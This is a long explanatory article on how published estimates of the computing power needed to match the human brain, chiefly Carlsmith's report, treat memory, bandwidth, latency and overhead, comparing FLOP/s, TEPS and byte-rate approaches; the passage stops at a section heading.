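# Memory, bandwidth and overhead assumptions in estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain

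## What FLOP/s measure and what else a computer needs

Estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain are estimates of how fast a computer would have to work to do what a brain does, such as understanding a page of English or writing a program. People make them mostly to help judge when AI systems might perform human tasks. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, based well-known forecasts on such figures. Carlsmith (2020), a philosopher, later examined the approach at length in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulting more than 30 experts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

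The usual unit of computing power is FLOP/s (floating point operations per second), which measures only arithmetic. A computer also has to store numbers and move them around, and it uses some of its capacity on overhead, meaning work that isn't part of the task itself. Carlsmith leaves these needs out of the figures by making the idealising assumption that memory and bandwidth are sufficient and overhead is small.

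### Amounts, rates and precision

A floating point number is the computer's version of scientific notation: some significant digits and an exponent. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is a floating point operation, or FLOP. FLOPs are a count of work. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in the ordinary way takes about two billion of them on any machine, fast or slow. FLOP/s is a rate, and a machine that sustains a trillion FLOP/s finishes those tables in two milliseconds. (Large numbers here take the form 1e12, which means 10 to the power 12, a trillion.)

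In the late 1970s, some numerical analysts counted a multiplication, the addition that followed it and the associated storage references together as one flop. By the end of the 1980s, the standard was to count each arithmetic operation as one flop and leave out storage references.

Writers use "FLOPS", "FLOPs" and "flops" for both the amount and the rate, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone in an online chat who wrote that the brain uses about 1e16 flops and that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, required about 1e23 flops for training, ten million times more than the brain. But the brain figure is a rate and the training figure is an amount, so dividing one by the other gives a time rather than a ratio of computing power. At 1e16 FLOP/s, a brain would take 1e7 seconds, a little under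 four months, to do as much arithmetic as GPT-3's training required.

A FLOP/s figure also means little without the precision of the numbers, which is how many bits each one occupies. The traditional sizes are 64 and 32 bits, but AI work often uses 16, 8 or even 4. Computers can generally multiply shorter numbers faster. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives three ratings for Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee: 3.17e17 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, 2e19 with 8-bit numbers and 4e19 with 4-bit numbers. The highest rating is about 126 times the lowest, for the same hardware. Comparing a brain estimate with a computer's rating therefore requires knowing the precision used for each.

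### One multiplication, start to finish

When a neural network multiplies a stored weight by an incoming signal, both numbers begin in main memory, which on chips that run AI systems is a stack of memory dies packed close to the processor. Memory capacity is how many bytes (groups of eight bits) a machine can hold within quick reach of its processors. A weight that does not fit there must come from slower memory. For one generation of the TPU, Google's AI chip, the link to the host computer's memory is close to 100 times slower than the chip's main memory, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, which engineers at Google DeepMind published in 2025.

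Next, the two numbers move from main memory, through a small fast store on the chip, to the arithmetic unit. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move along this path. The unit then multiplies the two numbers, which is the fastest step, and the product moves back to memory.

Moving numbers to and from memory can take much longer than multiplying them. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers requires reading four bytes and writing two, so six bytes move for one FLOP. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* lists the V100, an older graphics processor, at about 900 billion bytes per second of memory bandwidth and a top rate of 1.25e14 FLOP/s. That bandwidth is enough for about 150 billion of these multiplications a second, which is about 0.12% of the top rate, so the arithmetic units are idle the rest of the time.

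Programs escape this trap by using each number many times once it has arrived. The measure of how well they do so is arithmetic intensity, the FLOPs performed per byte moved from memory. NVIDIA sets out the reasoning with a simple model in which a program reads its input, calculates and writes its output:

- time for arithmetic = FLOPs ÷ the chip's top FLOP/s
- time for memory = bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

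If the chip can fetch the next numbers while it works on the present ones, the job takes as long as the slower of the two, fetching or arithmetic. If it cannot overlap them at all, the job takes the sum of the two times, which is at most double the longer one. Arithmetic limits the speed only when the program's arithmetic intensity exceeds the chip's ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth, which is about 139 FLOPs per byte for a V100 reading from main memory. NVIDIA gives the example of a neural network layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. When the layer handles a batch of 512 inputs, the chip uses each weight 512 times, the intensity is 315 FLOPs per byte, and arithmetic is the limit. When the same layer handles one input at a time on the same chip, the intensity falls to 1 and memory is the limit.

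This imbalance has been growing. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit FLOP/s of NVIDIA's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep widening.

A large program does not fit on one chip, so the product of our multiplication may have to move to another. Interconnect bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between separate chips or between nodes, which are boxes of chips that work as a unit. It is usually much lower than memory bandwidth. According to figures in How To Scale Your Model, the links along each direction of the network in one recent TPU carry about a twenty-fifth as many bytes per second as the chip's memory.

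Even a small product also takes time to arrive, and extra bandwidth does not shorten this delay, which is called latency. The same textbook gives the example of a small grid of 16 TPUs, where each hop between chips takes about a microsecond and the far corner is six hops away. A 1,000-byte message takes only about 0.02 microseconds to pass through one link at full speed, but no message can reach the far corner in less than about six microseconds. The speed of programs that send many small messages therefore depends more on latency than on bandwidth, and Ma and Patterson argue that this is true of serving a language model to users.

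Latency also matters inside a chip. Processors hide it by switching to other work while they wait, so they need other work to be available. NVIDIA gives the example of a single thread, one sequence of instructions, that reads 16 bytes and performs 16,000 operations on them. Nearly the whole chip sits idle because one thread can use only a tiny part of it, even though the thread's arithmetic intensity is 1,000 and, by the test above, arithmetic should be the limit. A brain estimate that gives only total FLOP/s does not show how much of the arithmetic can be done in parallel.

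A computer also has overhead, which is the operations, storage or time that its hardware or software uses beyond what the task itself needs. For our multiplication, the chip had to calculate where in memory the numbers were, issue the instructions to fetch them and keep track of which step came next. A count of FLOPs includes none of this. Overhead can also consist of FLOPs. For example, neural networks contain many zeros, and ordinary AI hardware still multiplies by them.

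### Peak and sustained speed

A chip's data sheet gives its peak FLOP/s, the highest rate its arithmetic units could reach if they were never idle. Manufacturers calculate it by multiplying the number of operations each processing block can do per clock cycle by the number of blocks and the number of cycles per second. Sustained FLOP/s is the rate a machine reaches while running a given program, and utilisation is the sustained rate divided by the peak.

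Utilisation can be high on suitable workloads but very low on others. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* puts the usual ceiling at 80 to 85% of the claimed peak for two recent NVIDIA processors and closer to 95% for TPUs. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer at the top of TOP500's November 2026 list, has a theoretical peak of 2.736e18 FLOP/s. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it sustained 2.198e18, about 80% of peak, on High Performance Linpack, the benchmark that decides the ranking. Linpack solves a dense system of equations and reuses its numbers heavily. A second benchmark, HPCG, solves a system in which most entries are zero, so the machine does little arithmetic on each number it fetches. LineShine scored 2.2e16 FLOP/s on HPCG, the best result in the world but only 0.8% of its peak, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

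How two computers compare can also depend on the benchmark. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, sustains 4.42e17 FLOP/s on Linpack, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026). That is about a quarter of the rate of El Capitan, the American machine in second place, but on HPCG Fugaku reaches 92% of El Capitan's rate. Which is faster, and by how much, depends on the program, and nobody has the program that would match a brain.

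Utilisation includes all operations, useful or not, so a chip that only multiplies by zero can still have a high sustained rate. Converting a FLOP/s requirement into hardware therefore takes two corrections, one for the time when arithmetic units are idle and one for the useless FLOPs they perform.

### Counting synapses

A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells specialised for sending and receiving signals. A neuron sends a signal by firing a spike, a brief electrical impulse that runs down a long fibre called the axon. The axon branches, and its endings meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and slightly raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. If that voltage passes a threshold, the receiving neuron fires. Neuroscientists summarise the size of this change as the synapse's weight,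 and changes in these weights are a large part of learning. Most estimates of the brain's computing power count synaptic events, each of which is one spike arriving at one synapse.

The commonest estimate is a product of three numbers, and Carlsmith uses these ranges:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
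| FLOPs per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
| **Product, in FLOP/s** | **1e13** | **1e17** |

The synapse count is based on an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. The firing rate is more contentious. Several earlier estimates assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second, and many of the experts Carlsmith consulted used between 1 and 10. Carlsmith goes lower mainly because spikes use energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings tend to give higher rates, but they may favour the more active cells. If the true average were 10, the top of the range would rise tenfold.

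In the simplest case, each event takes one FLOP. A spike either arrives or does not, so a model only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this, since most measurements suggest that a synapse stores only a few bits. The upper figure of 100 FLOPs allows for complications. For example, one published model uses 40 FLOPs to calculate how each synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

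The multiplication already includes an assumption about overhead, that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With 1,000 steps per second, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses need 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the number of FLOPs per update. The choice between these methods can therefore change the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

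Each neuron must also combine the inputs from its synapses and either fire or stay silent. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 1e11 neurons again gives a total of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks that learning plausibly fits in the same range and that other kinds of signalling would add little. However, the experts disagreed, and learning is a significant source of doubt.

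Carlsmith calls this approach the mechanistic method, because it estimates the FLOP/s needed for each of the brain's mechanisms, and gives it the most weight of the four methods in the report. The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, which sets a physical minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information, to put a ceiling on the FLOP/s required. The communication method uses the amount of information the brain moves around to estimate how much it can compute. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly.

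Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gives a probability of under 10% that more than 1e21 is required. These probabilities are one person's careful judgments about an unsettled science, and they assume the right software, which may be very hard to create. An amount of computing power that is enough may also be more than is necessary. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many would suffice for a new one, though a cleverer builder might need fewer.

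## How published estimates treat memory, communication and overhead

Every figure in Carlsmith's study, including the conclusion about 1e15 FLOP/s, depends on the idealising assumption set out in full under the heading "FLOP/s basics". The study assumes that resources other than FLOP/s are adequate to make full use of the FLOP/s, though not unrealistically abundant, and that overheads are not significant. Each part of this assumption sets aside something a real computer needs. Other writers set aside different things, often without saying so, which makes their figures hard to compare.

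### Carlsmith's assumption, part by part

Assuming that other resources are adequate for full use of the FLOP/s means assuming 100% utilisation, so peak and sustained FLOP/s are equal. The memory bandwidth required depends on the program's arithmetic intensity (FLOPs per byte of memory traffic). At 100 FLOPs per byte, 1e15 FLOP/s requires 1e13 bytes per second, and at one FLOP per byte it requires 1e15. The assumption covers both cases, so a reader cannot infer the bandwidth from the FLOP/s figure.

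The limit on abundance excludes computers with so much memory that they can store every answer in advance instead of doing arithmetic. A table of all the products of two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 entries, and a machine that holds it can multiply such numbers without performing any FLOPs. For two 32-bit numbers the table would need about 1.8e19 entries, and a table of suitable responses to everything a person might see or hear would be far larger still. Carlsmith gives a giant look-up table of this kind as the example of unrealistic abundance. Without the limit, the FLOP/s sufficient for any task would be close to zero. The limit is imprecise, however, and Carlsmith concedes in a note that less extreme trade-offs between FLOP/s and other resources might also complicate matters.

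On overheads, Carlsmith draws on conversations with Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The main concern, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, is that the brain stores long-term memory in the same place it computes. A conventional computer separates the two, so it might need many additional operations to locate, address and update each variable.

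Marblestone also raised the possibility that much of the brain's hardware is devoted to storing and retrieving memories. If so, leaving memory out of an estimate would omit a large part of the brain's work, and the remaining arithmetic would be a poor guide to the total.

Carlsmith concentrates on FLOP/s mostly for practical reasons. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, was investigating when it would become feasible to train different types of AI system, and needed brain estimates in FLOP/s as an input. The narrower focus also limited an already broad project, and the availability of FLOP/s had been a key contributor to recent progress in AI. Carlsmith also argues that it is useful in principle to isolate the arithmetic a time-limited computation requires, because a machine must perform it however much memory and bandwidth it has.

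As Carlsmith understands it, FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling, and none of these reasons is a claim that they are. For example, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store all the synaptic weights in his brain simulation, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. A count of that program's operations would include those added by the memory shortage as well as those the model itself needed.

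Carlsmith therefore warns that even readers who find the estimates credible cannot infer from them alone which concrete computers could match human task performance, because such computers must meet further constraints. The warning is easy to miss because the study's main chart plots the estimates beside the FLOP/s of real machines. Carlsmith also observes in the summary that the capacities of current computers cover the most plausible estimates, citing a V100 at about 1e14 FLOP/s and Fugaku at about 4e17. The V100 figure is roughly its peak, while the Fugaku figure is close to the rate it sustains on Linpack, so the two are not directly comparable.

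Some overhead also remains in Carlsmith's own numbers. The mechanistic method leaves out idle synapses, but one of the functional estimates starts with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that needs about 1e9 FLOPs to classify an image, and this count includes multiplications by zero. Carlsmith notes the mismatch and cites the chip maker Cerebras, which says hardware that cannot skip zeros wastes 50 to 98% of its multiplications. At those rates, the count is 2 to 50 times the useful work.

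### What other writers count

The quickest way to find what an estimate omits is to look at its unit and how the writer arrived at the figure. Carlsmith's literature review includes figures in calculations, synapse operations, bits and FLOPs per second. He notes that many of the estimates are informal and offer little justification for their background assumptions. The endnotes to the full study, on Open Philanthropy's website, quote the original reasoning, some of which concerns communication.

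Robert Freitas wrote in 1996 that 1e10 neurons, with 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes per second, handle about 1e14 bits per second. He divided this by 64, the number of bits in a supercomputer's words, and got about 1e12 FLOP/s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation in 1998 with larger inputs and 5 bits per signal. He treated each bit as roughly one operation and got 1e17 operations per second. For the same number of bits per second, the two conversions would give answers 64 times apart. Neither estimate depends on what the brain does with a signal after it arrives, so neither is really an estimate of arithmetic.

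Moravec's estimate begins with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, which has about a million output cells. Moravec assumed that each cell detects an edge or a movement 10 times per second and that each detection takes 100 calculations, for a total of 1e9 calculations per second. Scaling this up to the whole brain gave about 1e14. Moravec also stated how much memory would be needed, so a reader can compare a machine on both speed and memory, but these totals do not show how fast data must move between memory and processor.

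In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler compared the brain with existing AI systems. He took the FLOP/s that a system uses for a task, estimated what share of the brain's activity the same task occupies, and scaled up to the whole brain. Baidu's speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 needed about 1e9 FLOP/s to follow one speaker. If recognising speech takes at least 0.1% of the brain's capacity, the whole brain corresponds to at most 1e12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed about 1e11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second, and a share of 1% gives 1e13. Drexler estimated that a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s has 10 to 1,000 times the brain's capacity, and concluded that such a machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw computing capacity.

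The speech and translation systems ran on real computers and needed memory and bandwidth, but Drexler's ratios include only their FLOP/s. The omission matters because a machine can use the same arithmetic units for speech and then translation, but has to store what it has learned about both all the time. A machine with enough FLOP/s for any one human task could therefore still lack the memory for all of them.

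*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists storage and processing requirements separately for each level of detail at which a computer might copy a brain. The processing figures range from 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 1e43 FLOP/s for the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, the consensus was that the necessary level lies between a network of spiking neurons, at 1e18 FLOP/s, and a model that includes the brain's metabolism, at 1e25 FLOP/s. The 1e18 figure may be a slip. Carlsmith notes that the method used elsewhere in the same table, multiplying 1e15 synapses by 10 FLOPs and 1,000 time steps per second, gives 1e19 FLOP/s.

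These totals are higher than Carlsmith's partly because copying a brain is a more demanding aim than matching its performance. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, suggested testing for this kind of excess by applying the same method to a computer whose FLOP/s are already known. A V100 GPU performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, so a sound method should give roughly that figure. A method that simulated each of the V100's transistors would give a far larger one, and a very detailed model of a brain may similarly overestimate the FLOP/s needed to match its performance.

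Sandberg and Bostrom's collection of earlier estimates includes one by Fiala, from 2007, that is explicitly a data rate. It assumes 1e14 synapses, each with 48 bits to identify it, 72 bits to identify the two neurons it joins and 8 bits for its state, all updated 100 times a second. Fiala's total is 256,000 terabytes (2.56e17 bytes) per second. Multiplying the listed inputs gives only 1.6e17, so some of the data may be missing from the summary, and Carlsmith could not find the original paper on a quick search. Of the 16 bytes for each synapse, 15 record which synapse it is and what it connects. A brain does not have to store these addresses, because the connections are physically there. This is the overhead that Marblestone described, but here it takes the form of storage and traffic instead of extra operations.

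At the more detailed levels, Sandberg and Bostrom expected enough memory to become affordable sooner than enough processing power. But Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, not raw processing power, are now the primary hardware bottlenecks for simulations at the scale of mammalian brains. Much of the change probably occurred because the largest simulations use simplified neurons, which need little arithmetic for each synapse, and because the FLOP/s of processors have grown much faster than their bandwidth.

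Zanichelli and colleagues study emulation, which they define as reproducing the brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. Their finding shows that it is unsafe to assume adequate memory and bandwidth, but not that memory would also limit a system that only has to perform the same tasks, since such a system need not store a record for every synapse. They also consider the shortage of data about real brains a more fundamental limit than any hardware.

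Some writers interested only in task performance treat memory separately too. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers what it would take to run an AI with human-level general abilities. The essay starts with Carlsmith's mechanistic method, argues for modest reductions in the FLOP/s, and then makes a separate argument about memory.

The table sets these estimates side by side.

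| Estimate | Figure and what it counts | Assumed or given separately | Left out of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for synaptic events, firing decisions and learning | Assumes enough memory and bandwidth, and little overhead | Waiting, finding data in memory, running the program |
| Moravec | 1e14 calculations per second, scaled up from edge and motion detection | Gives memory beside speed | The rate at which data must move |
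| Drexler | Less than 1e15 FLOP/s, scaled up from AI systems | Assumes a share of the brain for each task | Memory and bandwidth |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s for the levels of detail their workshop favoured | Give storage for each level | The rate at which data must move |
| Fiala | 2.56e17 bytes per second to update every synapse | Gives the bits stored for each synapse | Arithmetic |
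| Zanichelli and colleagues | No single figure; they compare the hardware limits on brain simulations | Assume that the aim is to reproduce the brain's internal workings | Systems that do the same tasks by other means |

### Traversed edges per second

Another approach is to measure communication first and estimate arithmetic from it. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, proposed comparing brains and computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS).

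The unit comes from Graph 500, a benchmark for supercomputers. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. The benchmark builds a huge random graph in memory, then runs 64 searches one at a time, each following edges outward from a different starting node. The score is the number of edges followed per second. The searches involve hardly any floating point arithmetic. The computer spends its time fetching items from unpredictable places in memory and sending messages between processors, which a FLOP/s rating doesn't measure.

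A brain cannot run the benchmark, but it resembles a graph in which neurons are nodes and synapses are edges, and each spike that reaches a synapse traverses one edge. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* sets out the calculation:

- synapses in the brain: 1.8e14 to 3.2e14
- average spikes per second: 0.1 to 2
- product: 0.18e14 to 6.4e14 TEPS

Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had the best score of any computer at the time, 2.3e13 TEPS. On this measure, the brain was somewhere in the range from about as fast as Sequoia to thirty times faster.

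AI Impacts lists several assumptions behind the comparison. The comparison covers communication between neurons and leaves out what happens inside them. It treats a spike as equivalent to a traversed edge, although a spike's timing might carry extra information. One of the authors expected this to make less than about a factor of two difference. It also uses the average firing rate of neurons in place of the average rate at synapses, which would be wrong if neurons that fire more often had more or fewer synapses than those that fire less.

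It also assumes that the two graphs are similar enough, but they differ greatly. The biggest benchmark graphs had about 2e12 nodes with 32 links each. A brain has 1e11 nodes with several thousand links each, which is five to nine times as many links in total, so a computer would need more memory to hold it. But many of the brain's links may be local, and local links are easier to follow than the random ones in the benchmark.

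AI Impacts' TEPS estimate and Carlsmith's mechanistic method both use the number of synaptic events per second, which is the number of synapses multiplied by spikes per second, so doubt about firing rates affects both. AI Impacts presents TEPS as a relatively independent complement to estimates of computation, but the two are independent only in the next step, the conversion into FLOP/s. AI Impacts also argues that communication is much easier to measure than computation because spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance messages.

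For that step, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses the ratio between the two measures in eight supercomputers. These machines achieved 1 to 2 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, with a mean of 1.7 billion. If the same ratio holds in the brain, 0.18e14 to 6.4e14 TEPS corresponds to roughly 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. (The published arithmetic actually uses the median, 1.9 billion, but the difference is too small to matter.)

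A ratio of 1.7 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s is about 590 FLOPs per edge traversed, and so per synaptic event, whereas Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100. The higher figure measures the arithmetic capacity that the designers of eight supercomputers provided for each edge their machines could traverse, not the arithmetic that a synaptic event requires. Nearly all of that capacity is idle during the benchmark because the search uses so little arithmetic. The conversion assumes that the brain evolved the same ratio of arithmetic to communication capacity, and AI Impacts did not investigate how likely that is.

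The TEPS figure is more useful without the conversion. AI Impacts suggests reading it as a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to simulate a brain's neurons, connections and firing. That lower bound is one of the further constraints Carlsmith warns about.

### Christiano's comparison with one chip

Christiano also started with communication but measured it in bytes. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, he first estimated the information in a single spike. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing matters to the nearest thousandth of a second, each spike can occur at one of 1,000 possible moments, so it conveys about 10 bits. Even timing to the nearest millionth of a second would only double this to 20 bits.

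Christiano combined this with estimates of the total length of the brain's wiring. About 1e8 axons cross the corpus callosum, which joins the two halves of the brain, and they account for a significant fraction of total axon length. At 10 bits per second each, they carry about 1.25e8 bytes per second. Christiano put long-distance communication across the whole brain at no more than about 1e9 bytes per second, and short-distance communication, in which each neuron can reach about 10 million neighbours, at no more than about 1e11 bytes per second.

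A V100 can move about 1e12 bytes per second to and from its memory, ten times the brain's short-distance figure. It can exchange about 3e11 bytes per second with other chips, 300 times the long-distance figure. Christiano then applied the rule that if two computers are comparable in one respect and nothing is known about the others, the best guess is that they are comparable in those too. In Carlsmith's example, someone who knows only that Bob's cheesecake crusts are about as good as Maria's should guess that his fillings are too. Because the V100 communicates at least as fast as the brain, the rule suggests that the brain's computing power is comparable to the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s, or lower.

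### Why the two results disagree

AI Impacts estimates that matching the brain takes 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s, at least 100 times Christiano's estimate of 1e14 or less. They also disagree about the brain's communication capacity, which AI Impacts puts at or above that of the best supercomputer of 2014 and Christiano puts below that of a single chip.

Much of the disagreement between AI Impacts and Christiano comes from how they count spikes. Each spike arrives at thousands of synapses, and AI Impacts counts every arrival. Christiano's figures are close to the result of counting each spike once, as it leaves the neuron, because 1e11 neurons that each send 10 bits per second produce about 1.25e11 bytes per second. Counting each spike once is a reasonable way to measure information, since the thousands of copies are identical.

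In a brain, the branches of an axon deliver copies of each spike to its synapses. A computer that simulates synapses has to fetch a weight for each copy, because each synapse has its own. If each fetch moves one byte, AI Impacts' range becomes 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 bytes per second, the memory bandwidth of 18 to 640 V100s. AI Impacts' count is therefore the better guide for a machine that simulates every synapse, but a machine that does the same tasks in some other way may not need most of the copies, and Christiano's much lower figure could then be nearer the truth.

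The two comparisons also measure computers differently. AI Impacts uses TEPS scores, which are sustained rates on a task with an especially awkward pattern of memory access, so they include the time lost to latency and to finding data. Christiano uses the V100's rated bandwidths, which a program reaches only if it reads memory in a convenient order. This difference makes computers look weaker in AI Impacts' comparison than in Christiano's.

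AI Impacts and Christiano also convert communication to FLOP/s differently, but this does not explain the gap between their estimates. AI Impacts scales in proportion, while Christiano concludes only that the brain is probably no better than the chip. Proportional scaling would have made Christiano's estimate even lower. A V100 has about 100 FLOP/s for every byte per second of memory bandwidth, so 1e11 bytes per second would correspond to 1e13 FLOP/s. The long-distance figures would give only about 3e11 FLOP/s.

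Both methods take the ratio of communication to computation from particular machines, and that ratio keeps changing. Christiano pointed out that ordinary processors do less computation per unit of communication than the graphics processors used for AI, so a ratio from ordinary processors would imply very low FLOP/s for the brain. FLOP/s grew so much faster than memory bandwidth in NVIDIA's processors between 2012 and 2022 that a proportional conversion would have given the same brain nearly five times as many FLOP/s in 2022 as in 2012.

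Christiano's rule also applies only when there is no other information to use, and there is some about memory. Carlsmith extends the comparison to memory, noting that a V100 holds about 3e10 bytes and a brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. At one byte per synapse, storing them would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. If the brain also matches that many chips in computing power, the same rule gives 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s, thousands of times more than the estimate based on bandwidth. Carlsmith had not examined the communication estimates closely and gives them little weight.

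## What follows from a FLOP/s figure about a particular computer

An estimate that matching the human brain takes, say, 1e15 FLOP/s does not establish whether a particular computer could do what a person does, since a faster machine might fail and a slower one might succeed. It supports only a weaker conclusion, about a machine whose other parts are in proportion to its processing speed.

### What it means for a figure to be enough

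A figure of F FLOP/s is enough, in Carlsmith's sense, if for any cognitive task a human brain can perform, some program would perform it at F FLOP/s on a computer with negligible overhead and sufficient other resources. A task is a specified relationship between inputs and outputs, often with a deadline. Carlsmith's examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, producing code that solves it, and, within a week, reviewing a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* about as well as an average reviewer would.

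F has to cover only what one typical brain can do, not the best human performance at every task at once. If a task also needs a body, F covers only the brain's share. F has no bearing on whether the machine would be conscious.

### A machine faster than F

Suppose two computers can each sustain 1e15 FLOP/s when they aren't waiting for data, but one has 80 gigabytes of memory (8e10 bytes) and the other has a petabyte (1e15 bytes), 12,500 times as much. Suppose also that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and that the program that does so stores one byte for each of the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. The petabyte machine can hold all of this data in memory, but the 80-gigabyte machine can hold less than a thousandth of it and would spend most of its time waiting for the rest to arrive from slower storage.

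The two machines have the same FLOP/s, so nobody could tell from F which would work. The petabyte machine might also fail if its memory were too slow or the links between its chips had too little bandwidth. The same program must have enough of every resource at once, and F describes only one of them.

The 80-gigabyte machine might still be enough, because some other program might perform the same tasks without storing anything for each synapse, and might fit easily in memory. But comparing FLOP/s doesn't settle whether the machine is sufficient.

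The computer must also be able to limit its arithmetic to the synapses where a spike has arrived. The mechanistic method counts no work for idle synapses, so Carlsmith assumes access to this kind of arithmetic, which he calls "sparse FLOP/s". At the firing rates he assumes, a chip that had to update every synapse each millisecond would do 1,000 to 10,000 times as much synaptic arithmetic, so its peak rating greatly overstates its useful capacity for this task.

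### A machine slower than F

A machine with less than F may still be able to do the job. Carlsmith illustrates this with an old bridge. A builder who counts 100,000 bricks in it knows that 100,000 are enough for another like it, but not how few a better design would need. A neighbour with 60,000 bricks therefore learns very little from the count about whether they are enough for a bridge.

The brain need not perform anything like a FLOP, so an estimate first has to work out how many FLOP/s would do the same work as the brain's own operations. This conversion adds uncertainty. If the conversion is right, the resulting figure would be enough to match the brain, but the minimum is still unknown.

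Carlsmith treats how far the minimum might lie below F as a separate and difficult question. He finds it plausible that less than 1e13 FLOP/s would be enough, even for a fairly brain-like model. Paul Christiano, however, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. If so, F could not be far above the minimum for those tasks, but Carlsmith did not investigate the idea.

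Artificial systems give some reason to expect that the first program to succeed at a task will use more computing than the task requires. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on hardware and AI forecasts, cites a finding that better algorithms halved the computing needed for the same result on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, every 16 months. Nobody knows whether programs that match the whole range of human tasks would improve at a similar pace.

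### "Equivalent to the brain"

People often shorten "F is enough" to "F is the computing power of the brain". The bridge shows what is wrong with this too. If the old bridge is steel, there is no obvious answer to how many bricks are equivalent to it, although bricks can certainly make a bridge. Carlsmith sorts the things people might mean by the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s into four groups:

- the FLOP/s needed to perform the same tasks by any method
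- the FLOP/s needed to perform them in a way that resembles the brain's
- the FLOP/s needed by a system that people, or some stated process such as training or evolution, could actually find
- a number based on some other analogy with computers, such as how many operations the brain performs per second

F is closest to the number of FLOP/s needed by any method, but is only an upper bound on it.

If a computer must resemble the brain, there is still the question of how closely. Carlsmith gives the example of the MOS 6502, an old microprocessor, running the video game Donkey Kong. Playing the game "the way the chip does it" could mean simulating every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the larger units that the gates make up. Each choice gives a different number of FLOP/s, and nothing about the chip makes one of them correct. Similarly, a model of the brain could divide work between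 two hemispheres as the brain does, but do everything within each hemisphere in a way entirely unlike the brain.

Carlsmith prefers to define findability as the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to perform these tasks will use, because that figure is most relevant to when such systems will arrive. Estimating it requires knowledge of future research and training methods as well as of brains.

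The brain's total number of operations per second depends on what one counts, since far more ion channels open and close each second than spikes arrive at synapses. Carlsmith thinks a more promising analogy is the minimum FLOP/s needed to perform any useful task a very skilled programmer could make the machine do. For a V100 this gives about 1e14, as it should. For a brain, one would have to decide what counts as programming. Teaching a person probably does, but adjusting their synapses directly might amount to building a different device.

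These meanings could give numbers several orders of magnitude apart. Even if 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match one brain, a computer with 1e16 FLOP/s doesn't necessarily match ten. It might do the work of hundreds of people if it has an efficient program and plenty of memory, or fail to do the work of one if it has too little memory.

### A balanced machine, and the odds for an ordinary one

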